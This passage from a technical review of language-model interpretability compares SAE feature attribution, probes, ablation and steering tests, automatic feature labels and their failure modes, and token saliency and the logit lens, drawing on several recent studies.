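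When Guo and colleagues ablated one feature at a time, gradients correctly predicted the sign of the change in 91 to 97% of all the cases with any effect, depending on the model. Probes were correct in 17 to 35%. They scored below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing partly because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe uses only the last token, where about 30% of the candidate features in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models were never active. It had to predict zero for these features, even though they had a non-negligible attribution from earlier tokens.

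Averaging over all the prompt's tokens almost eliminated the zero predictions but did not solve the problem, because the probe's sign still differed from the attribution's in 16 to 54% of cases. The gradient's predictions were less exact than the sign agreement suggests. Their correlation with the measured effects was 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only 0.60 and 0.57 in the Gemma models.

The researchers then used each of several scores to choose up to ten features per task, and ablated each set on prompts they had not used to compute the attribution scores. The sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by the probe's slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger average effects in 24 of the 28 than sets chosen by the difference in average activity between prompts with high and low outputs. That rule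 is the most similar to the activation differences described earlier, and on Gemma-2-2B attribution's average advantage over it was practically zero. Attribution beat FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the uncertainty range for its average advantage included zero. A set does well on these tests if it has any large effect on the answer's log-probability, which is what attribution estimates, but an investigator may want a feature with a particular kind of effect.

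### Stronger steering

With very weak steering, attribution matched the sign of the measured response in all 380 cases. A gradient is by definition the response to a very small change, and this steering changed the answer's probability by a median of less than 0.1%, so the match mostly confirms that the researchers calculated the gradients correctly. Even with steering this weak, the probe's slopes were about 130 to 400 times the measured response.

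Guo and colleagues' harder test used stronger steering. For each task, they identified the candidate feature with the largest response per unit of steering, then counted how often each score ranked that feature first. Choosing at random would pick it in 3.3 of the 28 cases on average.

| Strength of steering | Attribution | Probe's slope | FDFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 28 | 2 | 4 |
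| 10 standard deviations | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 × maximum activation | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 × maximum activation | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 × maximum activation | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The standard deviations are of the last token's projection onto the feature's direction, and the maximum is the feature's highest activation on the evaluation prompts. Attribution keeps a clear advantage up to about twice the maximum and loses most of it at five times the maximum, where its estimate was off by more than half for 65 to 74% of the candidate features. Templeton and colleagues sometimes steered even more strongly, so a high attribution is weak evidence about the effect of steering that strongly.

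### Attribution for a probe instead of the model

Xie and Al-Moubayed ran film reviews through GPT-2 Small and trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, on the SAE features at each review's last token. The probes predicted whether a human had labelled the review positive or negative. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the probe's prediction, using integrated gradients, gradient times activation (measured from an average), and SHAP. SHAP comes from game theory and, in principle, averages the difference a feature makes over every possible order of adding the features.

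All three methods gave the same scores for the linear probe. Their rankings for the neural network had pairwise correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. To measure real effects, the researchers steered GPT-2 with each of 116 features and recorded the change in the logit difference ("wonderful" minus "awful"). The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the measured effects, first ignoring signs and then including them.

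| Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all three methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, weights alone | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network, integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural network, gradient times activation | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed's main point is that methods can agree because they make similar calculations about the same probe, so their agreement is no evidence that a feature affects the language model. The table supports this.

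The failure to predict direction has a simpler cause, at least for the linear probe. The researchers averaged each feature's score over 2,000 reviews, which for a feature with weight $w_j$ gives

$$w_j\,\big(\bar{f}_j^{\;\text{evaluation}} - \bar{f}_j^{\;\text{background}}\big)$$

The background is a set of 100 other reviews. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so their averages differ only by chance. A feature with a weight of 2, an average of 0.50 and a background average of 0.52 scores −0.04. If the background average were 0.48, it would score +0.04. The sign of the score is therefore close to random, which would explain why the weight alone predicted direction so much better.

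Scores for individual reviews do not have this problem, and they predicted the direction of the ablation effect better than the averaged scores did. But among the features active in a review, their correlation with the direction was still only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. When inactive features were included, the individual scores also seemed to predict the size of the effect far better than the averaged scores (for the linear probe, 0.41 against −0.27). This advantage disappeared when the researchers left those features out. Ablating an inactive feature does nothing, so a score can look accurate merely because it is low for inactive features.

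The remaining gap between these results and those of Guo and colleagues is probably mainly due to the choice of what to explain. Xie and Al-Moubayed attributed the output of a probe and then measured effects on GPT-2, while Guo and colleagues took the gradient of the same model output they later measured. Guo and colleagues also made a fairly direct comparison possible by testing the model's gradients and a probe's predictions on the same ablations, and the probe did far worse. Xie and Al-Moubayed's probes were even further removed from the model's behaviour because they learned to predict human labels, not GPT-2's output, so a feature could help them recognise a positive review without making GPT-2 more likely to write "wonderful".

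Other differences may contribute. Xie and Al-Moubayed's attributions covered only the last token, while their ablations changed the feature at every token. When they restricted steering to the last token, SHAP's correlation with the size of the effect rose from 0.21 to 0.28 for the neural network. They also reported rank correlations, which are harder to get right than signs. Nobody has repeated their experiment with gradients of GPT-2's own logits, so we don't know how much of the gap this would close. Their results are a good reason not to explain a model by attributing a probe's output, but they are only weak evidence against attributing the model's own output.

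### Added and deleted words

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. In one set, they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful." to the end of a neutral sentence. In the other, they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then tested whether attribution scores could separate the features whose activation had changed from randomly chosen ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed feature scores above an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC was 0.792 for added clauses and 0.520 for deleted words.

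This measures how well attribution finds features that responded to the edit, not features that affected the output. When the researchers ablated the features to measure their effects, those effects had a correlation with attribution of 0.54 for additions and 0.25 for deletions. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs, so the deleted words mattered. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word changes many features by small amounts. Position may also matter, because the added word always came just before the final full stop, the only token where they computed attribution, while the deleted word could be anywhere in the sentence.

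An investigator who asks why a model failed to mention something faces a similar problem. The features that would have led the model to mention it may be inactive, and the active features may not reveal what is missing.

### Features a probe uses and features the model uses

The same distinction applies to features, since some are good indicators of what is in the text and others are good at changing the output. Guo and colleagues cite *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (2025), by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, as one of several studies in which the two kinds of evidence rarely coincided.

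Tiwari and colleagues tested this on a probe for truth. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded the logit of "True" minus that of "False". Their probe, a single direction in the activations, separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's, and separately by the average absolute gradient of the logit difference. The top 100 features of the two rankings had 12 in common, well above the 0.6 expected by chance. But the other 88 features most aligned with the probe were not among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

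They then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed between "True" and "False". The last column gives the relative change in the probe's output.

| Features ablated | Answers changed | Change in probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by a learned mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
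| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. The probe-aligned features also made up more of the activation, 13.9% of its length compared with 5.7%, so removing too little of the activation cannot explain their weaker effect on answers.

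Differences between the studies may explain why the poor result for the largest gradients seems to contradict Guo and colleagues. Tiwari and colleagues did not multiply the gradient by the activation, so their ranking can favour inactive features, like E in the invented example, a possibility they mention themselves. They also took absolute values, so their set could include features that favour "True" and others that favour "False", whose effects partly cancel when they are ablated together. Guo and colleagues avoided this by choosing their sets by the sum of the signed attributions. The studies also measured different outcomes, and an ablation can shift the logits considerably without changing the answer.

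More surprisingly, the learned mask found the set of features with the largest effect on the model. Tiwari and colleagues trained the mask to reproduce the probe's output from as few features as possible, taking into account both a feature's alignment with the probe and its activation. The mask is therefore a kind of attribution for a probe, an approach that worked badly for Xie and Al-Moubayed.

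The likely reason is that the model used this probe's direction. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the whole direction from the activations, 18.1% of the answers changed, about as many as with the mask's 16 features. Xie and Al-Moubayed did not report such a test for their probes. Before attributing a probe's output to features, an investigator should therefore remove the probe's direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect the probe's features to explain it.

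The ablations also didn't make the model honest. In a separate run on 800 statements, ablating the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The imbalance is partly because 710 of the answers were originally "True", but 12% of those changed, compared with 4% of the "False" answers. The features help to produce the answer "True", and the experiment provides no evidence that they are features for deception.

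### Weaknesses of ablation and steering as tests

All these studies treat the measured effect of an intervention as the ground truth, but that effect depends on how the researchers intervened. In steering, the strength matters most. When Guo and colleagues steered with their candidate features at the maximum activation, the model's most likely first answer token changed in 5 to 22% of cases. At five times the maximum, it changed in 30 to 68%. An investigator who keeps raising the strength will often change the answer eventually. Comparing the strength with the feature's usual range shows whether the model could plausibly reach such a state without steering.

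The result of an ablation also describes an artificial state of the model, though this does not make ablation invalid. Ablation seems safer because zero is an ordinary value for most features, but a feature may never be zero while everything else stays the same. In the groups of prompts that Guo and colleagues studied, more than 99% of the length of the average change from a typical ablation lay outside the variation they had observed.

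The measured effect also depends on the comparison run. Xie and Al-Moubayed replaced GPT-2's activation with the SAE's reconstruction in both runs, with and without the change to the feature. This kept them from mistaking reconstruction error for an effect of the feature, but they measured the feature's effect in a model without the error term. Guo and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues kept the error term and subtracted only the features' contributions, which is closer to the run an investigator wants to explain.

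Ablating a single feature can fail to reveal its role when other features are redundant with it, and ablating more features together does not always solve the problem. Tiwari and colleagues removed the features high in both rankings cumulatively, beginning with the most important. The share of changed answers rose to 31% with 96 features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the last thirty pushed the answer the other way. Someone who had ablated only the full set would have seen no change in 90% of answers. An investigator should therefore ablate groups of several sizes and record changes in the logits as well as in the answer.

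Random features are a necessary control, but matching only their number makes the test too easy to pass. If 100 of 16,384 features are active on a token, a random set of 16 contains on average 0.1 active features, so ablating it usually does nothing. A fairer comparison is a random set that is as active as the chosen set or removes as much of the activation. The most convincing control in Tiwari and colleagues' study is therefore the set most aligned with the probe, which removed more of the activation than the chosen set but changed fewer answers.

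A ranking should be tested on new prompts because it can fit peculiarities of the prompts used to make it. In five repeated runs, Tiwari and colleagues found that ablating features high in both rankings changed 10.5% of the answers, against 5.9% for an equal number of features high only in the probe's ranking. When they made the rankings on half of the statements and ablated on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%, so the difference fell from 4.6 to 3.7 percentage points. The number of features tested also matters. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's first random sample of 20 features, the linear probe's attributions had a correlation of −0.08 with the size of steering effects, but the average over ten such samples was 0.26.

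Testing a feature on new prompts helps to establish what it does in general, but an investigator who wants to explain one answer still needs to test it on the original prompt. The effect on $m$ for that prompt has practically no sampling error, because the model computes the same probabilities each time. If the effect disappears when she rewords the prompt, the feature may still have contributed to the original answer, but she cannot assume that it explains similar answers to other prompts.

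## Labelling features with automatic descriptions, and how the labels mislead

Rankings and interventions give an investigator a list of features identified only by number. The labels that describe what these features represent usually come from another language model and can be wrong, so she can find a real cause of the behaviour and still misdescribe it.

### How a model writes and scores a description

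The usual procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023). They applied it to single neurons, and OpenAI published descriptions and scores by GPT-4 for every neuron in GPT-2. Bricken and colleagues, among others, extended it to SAE features. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large corpus and collect texts on which the feature is active, usually the ones with the strongest activations.
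2. Show these texts and their activations to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a short description of what activates the feature.
3. Give a language model the description and some further texts, without the activations, and ask it to predict where the feature is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

In *simulation* scoring, the model predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This takes a lot of compute, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues introduced two simpler tests in 2024. In *detection* scoring, the model only judges whether a text contains any token on which the feature is active. In *fuzzing*, it sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature is active on those tokens.

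The invented numbers below show how a label can score well and still miss most of what activates a feature. The label is "coffee", and each word appears in a separate text.

| Word | Real activation | Prediction from the label |
|---|---|---|
| espresso | 10 | 10 |
| latte | 9 | 10 |
| tea | 2 | 0 |
| cup | 2 | 0 |
| breakfast | 2 | 0 |
| river | 0 | 0 |
| engine | 0 | 0 |
| tax | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.97 because the two large values dominate the calculation, even though the label misses three of the five words that activate the feature. Detection scoring depends on which texts the test includes. If the test includes the two texts that activate the feature most strongly and two that don't activate it, the label is correct for all four. If it includes all eight texts, the label is correct for five.

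Weak activations matter because the investigator's prompt may contain one. In the earlier invented example, feature C had the largest effect even though its activation was only 3. If C reaches 60 on the texts used to write its label, the label may not fit the token she is studying.

In an announcement that AI Singapore republished in 2024, OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of its early automatic descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did.

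### Broad labels and false rules

Bills and colleagues had already noticed that descriptions were often too broad. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-9B. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, feature 1943 has the default label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about HTML that fitted this label did not activate the feature at all. The paper's method described the feature as references to the Dart programming language and certain parts of its libraries. A sentence based on that description produced an activation of 135.5, above the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded, 80.6.

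A label can also be precise but wrong. GPT-5 described feature 31936 in a Llama-3.1-8B SAE as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", but a sentence with the verbs "checks", "signs" and "sends" did not activate it. He and colleagues' method described the feature as film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence with three such titles produced an activation of 12.4, compared with a recorded maximum of 3.0. "Hates" is a verb of the kind GPT-5 described, so the wrong rule may have fitted every example GPT-5 was given. Testing sentences with other verbs exposes the mistake. The new description may not be exactly right, since one sentence doesn't show whether the feature also responds to "hates" outside film titles.

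He and colleagues also ran a broader test on 300 features from the same Llama SAE. For each feature, a model wrote five sentences to fit the default label and five unrelated ones. The sentences that fitted the label activated the feature more strongly, on average, for only 49% of the features. Bad labels may not explain all of these failures, because Tian and colleagues found that some features fail to activate even on texts that closely resemble their examples.

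### Missed spelling and missed context

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Some features behaved as labelled. One labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

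Another feature, in layer 29, has the label "references to coffee" but responds to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers steered against it and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". A feature labelled as the word "Morocco" is also active on "morsel" and "morals". An explanation that used these labels would wrongly refer to coffee when the text was about a funeral, and to Morocco when it was about ethics.

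Other labels leave out the context that a feature needs. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responds mainly to what follows "cup of" or "drank", even if that is "poison", and is not active on the word "coffee" alone. Some labels are instead too narrow. A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences is also active on "exposure" in a passage about photography.

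A label can also describe only a small part of a feature's activity. Ronge and colleagues found that a feature labelled as mentions of climate change is active on 96.67% of tokens. An investigator can check a feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, with almost no work, and would then know not to read such a label as an explanation.

Ronge and colleagues looked at individual cases, so their findings don't show how common these problems are. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, tried to sort all 16,384 features of one Gemma-2-9B SAE. Three language models described each feature, and every description received a detection score, a fuzzing score and an embedding score, which measures whether the description is closer in meaning to activating texts than to other texts. Three experts then worked separately with five categories:

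- *Well explained*: the descriptions capture the pattern in the activating texts.
- *Missed syntax*: they leave out a shared spelling or word form.
- *Missed context*: they leave out a shared topic, domain or tone.
- *Noisy activation*: the activating texts have no coherent pattern to describe.
- *Incoherent splitting*: two features divide one concept arbitrarily.

Each expert made 138 to 168 judgements by hand in about two hours, and a classifier trained on these judgements sorted the remaining features. The table gives the final counts.

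| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |

All three results put about half the features in the first category and most of the rest in the second. If this is right, most of the failures come from the SAE, and a better explainer would not fix them. But nearly all the labels come from the classifiers, which were not very accurate. Kim and colleagues checked the classifiers' labels against a reference set of 233 features that one researcher had judged with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The labels reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the five categories) of 0.23 to 0.29, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' judgements. The classifiers probably did better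 on features outside the reference set, because many of those in it were chosen for being hard to classify. Even so, the counts for the smaller categories are very uncertain.

The reference set also shows a weakness of automatic scores. A rule that used fixed thresholds instead of human judgement recognised only 10% of the noisy features and wrongly classed 58% of them as well explained. In the experts' results, including the classifiers' labels, 67 to 87% of the noisy features were recognised.

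### One label for many features

An accurate label can still fail to distinguish one feature from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) counted repeated labels among 722 features that Marks and colleagues had described by hand in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. The features had only 235 different labels between them, and 82.1% shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" belonged to 101 features, across both models and four kinds of component. Notes on some of these features mention algebra, scientific texts or several languages, but the short label omits these details.

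McCann measures the ambiguity in bits. If $n_a$ of the $N$ features have label $a$, a reader who knows the label has $\log_2 n_a$ bits of uncertainty left about which feature it refers to. The average is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a = 2.85$$

which is the same uncertainty as choosing among about seven equally likely features. For "plural nouns" it is $\log_2 101 = 6.7$ bits. Detection scoring can't reveal this problem, because it tests each feature separately. If two features are active on the same test texts and have the same label, they get the same score.

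The figure of 82.1% is probably too high for SAEs in general. Many of the features came from circuits for subject–verb agreement, which would explain why so many concern plural nouns. McCann acknowledges that some of the repetition may also be harmless, because a model can represent the same concept in several layers. McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat even more but did not test this. They may repeat less often word for word, because they are usually longer. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features in Llama whose labels mention coffee, but only three had identical labels, "references to coffee". Those three responded to different words in the same text, and steering with them had different effects.

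Small differences in the wording of labels are not very informative either. Layer 18 alone has five features with slightly different coffee labels, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label and measured how active all five features were on each list. The intended feature was the most active on only two of the five lists. The test was small, but an investigator who explains an answer by café culture rather than coffee would be reading too much into the label.

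He and colleagues checked for near-repetition more systematically, using 2,000 features from a Llama SAE. They took the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions and measured what share were also among the 10% with the most similar labels. The share was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7% for their own. Labels unrelated to directions would be expected to give 10%, so the default labels did worse than random. One possible reason is that the least similar directions can be partly opposite, and similar labels may be appropriate for features that represent opposites, such as singular and plural.

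### What activates a feature and what the feature does

The standard procedure labels a feature by describing the texts that activate it. Readers can easily mistake the label for a description of how the feature affects the output, which may be quite different.

OpenAI's "provocative" feature, the one that topped both of Dupre la Tour and Mossing's attribution rankings, is a good example. Dupre la Tour and Mossing described it in three ways:

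- From the texts that activate it most, GPT-5 described it as long political argumentation about policy, ideological conflict and emotionally charged public debate.
- The tokens whose output vectors are closest to its direction include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil".
- From answers written under steering, GPT-5 described its effect as provocative, aggressive and incendiary, often with violent or extreme rhetoric.

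These descriptions may all be correct. But suppose an investigator wants to know why a model gave harmful advice, and the top feature on her list is labelled only as political argumentation. She might dismiss it as irrelevant, or conclude that the model treated the question as political. The description from steered answers makes the connection to harmful advice much easier to see, but it comes from artificially strong activation and may exaggerate what the feature does on an ordinary prompt.

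A label that predicts a feature's activations well may still be a poor guide to what intervening on the feature will do. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL in two ways. The first test was whether a neuron was active on all texts that mention the described concept and only those. The second was whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model used the concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates on the first test and little or no success on the second.

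For SAE features the results are better but uneven. He et al. used a test from Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al. (2025), in which a judge reads three sets of texts, one steered with the feature and two steered with random features, and picks the set that matches the label. Random guessing would succeed 33% of the time. The default labels succeeded for 69% of the features in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B but for only 33% in layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B, where no method did better than 40%. An investigator could not safely infer from a label in that Gemma layer what ablating or steering the feature would do.

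### Active in one place because of another

Explainers usually see which tokens activated a feature, and may describe only those tokens. But attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the feature may be active on one word because of an earlier one. Ronge and colleagues found a coffee feature that is active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa".

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied this effect in a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. To find out why, they attributed the feature's activation, as the target $m$, to the image patches. The influential region contained spilled pills, some distance from the floor patch, and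 the feature was active only when the image also showed a frowning face. The most active patch alone would have suggested a feature for floors or backgrounds.

Han and colleagues checked the method by starting with a blank image and adding patches back. The feature's activation recovered faster when they first added the patches with the highest attribution than when they first added those where the feature had been most active. They also judged by eye, for the first 100 features in each layer, whether the activation and its cause were in different places. Features with this mismatch were rare before layer 9, and their share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. Nobody knows the share for language models, and the paper leaves that question for future work. In text, an investigator can make a similar check by replacing the earlier words and seeing whether the feature stays active on the same token.

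### High scores from random networks

Descriptions can score well even when the network has learned nothing. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Llama-3.1-70B then described 100 features from each SAE and judged the descriptions by fuzzing. In the larger models, descriptions of features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Descriptions scored close to chance in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector.

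The control suggests why the others did well. In a random transformer, each word still starts with the same vector every time it occurs, so an SAE can learn a feature for a single word, and a label that names the word will be correct. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a feature's activity over tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random ones it stayed lower. The trained features were therefore different, but the fuzzing score hardly registered the difference. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores did separate a trained one-layer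 model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest model, which narrowed as the models grew.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder weights that determine when each feature is active. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these baselines came close to fully trained SAEs:

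| Measure | Baselines | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |

They also tested SAEs on artificial data, where the true features were known. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and some directions were far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its data well without finding the right features, though how many it finds depends heavily on its design.

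The soft-frozen baseline is only partly random. Training can turn a starting direction $u$ into $0.8\,u + 0.6\,v$, where $v$ is any direction perpendicular to $u$. The feature can then have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with whatever direction is useful, while two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When only the directions are fixed, the encoder can also still learn when a feature should be active, which is all a description score tests. The baselines may therefore score well partly because of what they learn in training.

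Bills and colleagues designed these scores to measure how well a description predicts activations, and the scores can be defended on those terms. Heap and colleagues themselves suggest that an SAE on a random network may faithfully describe the simple computation the network performs, and they accept that some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation. But a good score doesn't show that the model uses a feature to produce its answer. A description can score 0.9 even if the feature only detects a word in the input and the model never uses it.

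### Better descriptions

Several methods improve a description by using examples that contradict it. Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and had it revise the description after seeing the neuron's activations on them, which raised the scores. He and colleagues use the same idea to train an explainer. They teach a model to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels from feature directions, then have it write six candidate descriptions for each feature. Another model writes four texts from each candidate. The candidate whose texts activate the feature most becomes the preferred answer, and a plausible candidate that does clearly worse becomes the rejected one. After two rounds of training on these pairs, they tested the explainer on new features. The table gives the results for layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

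| Source of the label | New sentences that activate the feature | Fitting sentences beat unrelated ones | Judge recognises the steered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 33.9 | 49.0 | 69.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7 | 61.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5 | 54.5 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| SAEExplainer | 58.4 | 68.0 | 76.0 |

A sentence counts in the first column if it reaches at least half of the highest activation recorded. Much of the improvement over the default labels comes from using a stronger explainer, and even with the best labels, about four sentences in ten fail to activate the feature. Training on activations can also make descriptions worse at capturing a feature's effect on the output. This happened when He and colleagues increased the number of candidates from two to ten in a Gemma model, although the descriptions became better at activating features.

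McCann proposes a different kind of contrast for shared labels, which compares each feature with its neighbours, the features most often active on the same texts. A judge sees one text that activates only the first feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and picks the one that fits the label better. "Plural nouns" would score about 0.5, or chance, if it fitted both features equally well. McCann estimates that this takes about 32 times as many judgements as a detection score, and has not yet tried it.

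Descriptions based on contrasting examples still cover only what activates a feature. To describe its effects, Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed using the model's output as evidence. The second and third descriptions of the "provocative" feature were made this way, from its nearest output tokens and from steered answers. An investigator needs at least one such description to claim that a feature produced an answer, and can report it next to the usual activation-based description when the two differ.

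Using several explainers exposes some errors, because a false rule is less likely to appear in all their descriptions. Kim and colleagues grouped similar phrases from their three explainers and showed the experts where the explainers agreed. They warn that this agreement may reflect biases the models share. Seeing the agreement can also influence the experts' judgements. One expert read the shared phrases before the activating texts and later changed three judgements from "needs revision" to "well explained". Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring and recommend looking at the texts first. The two experts who did so did not show this effect.

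People can also test whether a label is useful. He et al. showed three people a label and two similar texts, only one of which activated the feature, and asked them to pick the right one. Out of 50 features, they picked correctly for an average of 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default labels and 43.7 with SAEExplainer's, while guessing would give 25. Nobody can do this for a whole SAE, but an explanation of a model's behaviour usually depends on a handful of features. For each of these, an investigator can read texts that activate the feature about as strongly as her prompt does. She can also write a few sentences that fit the label but differ from the examples, and see whether the feature activates on them.

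## Comparison with token saliency and the logit lens

To explain an answer with SAE features, an investigator needs a trained SAE, a ranking of the features and labels for them, and each of these can introduce errors. Token saliency and the logit lens take less work and need none of the three. Token saliency scores the words of the prompt by their influence on the output, and the logit lens translates a middle-layer activation directly into words.

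### Token saliency

Before the first layer, the model turns each input token $t$ into a vector $e_t$, called its embedding. Two common saliency scores use the gradient of the behaviour's score $m$ with respect to this vector:

$$\lVert \nabla_{e_t} m \rVert \qquad \text{and} \qquad e_t\cdot\nabla_{e_t} m$$

The length of the gradient of $m$ with respect to a token's embedding is the fastest rate at which $m$ can change as the embedding moves. Gradient × input is the dot product of that gradient and the embedding. It is the attribution formula with the embedding in place of a feature's contribution $f_i d_i$, and it estimates how much $m$ would fall if the investigator replaced the embedding with zeros. One backward pass is enough to score every token in the prompt.

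Token saliency has the same problems with saturation and redundancy as feature attribution. Its errors may well be larger than those for features in a middle layer, since Marks and colleagues found ordinary attribution least accurate for the earliest parts of the network.

Gradients can also be noisy. Suppose that $m$ depends on a single number $a$, with a small ripple on top of a straight line:

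$$m(a) = a + 0.1\sin(50a)$$

The ripple changes $m$ by at most 0.1, but it makes the gradient swing between −4 and 6. Gradient × input is 5.8 at $a = 1$ and −3.8 at $a = 1.06$. Actually setting $a$ to zero lowers $m$ by similar amounts from the two points, 0.97 from the first and 1.10 from the second. A common remedy is to average the gradients over many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added, which here gives a value close to the correct slope of 1.

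Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues gave the best-known warning about saliency in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took trained image classifiers, replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, and recalculated the maps meant to show which pixels mattered. Maps made from plain gradients changed, but those from two popular refinements, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, barely did. These maps had looked convincing because they outlined the objects in the picture, which an edge detector can do without any classifier. Heap and colleagues' experiments with random transformers are a similar warning about the scores given to descriptions of SAE features.

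Gradient × input has a related weakness on text. Because the score contains $e_t$, a token whose embedding has a large norm tends to score highly even when the gradient is random. An investigator can check for this by randomising the layer weights in a copy of the model and seeing whether the same tokens still score highest.

She can also test a saliency score by replacing a word and running the model again. Testing every token this way in a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,000 runs, while ablating every active feature in the earlier example takes 300,000. Replacing a word also gives the model text it could plausibly encounter, whereas an all-zero embedding corresponds to no word.

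Even a perfect saliency method rates only the tokens in the input. In the Kobe Bryant example, it could show that "Kobe", "Bryant" and "capital" mattered, but it could not identify California or the Lakers, because the prompt does not mention them.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats a middle-layer activation as if it were the model's last. A transformer normally rescales its final activation, a step called normalisation, before applying the output matrix $W_U$. The logit lens applies both steps to the activation $x^{(\ell)}$ at layer $\ell$:

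$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x^{(\ell)})\big)$$

The logit lens gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities are the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing to the residual stream.

Apart from the normalisation and the softmax, this calculation is linear, so an SAE can split it into the contributions of single features:

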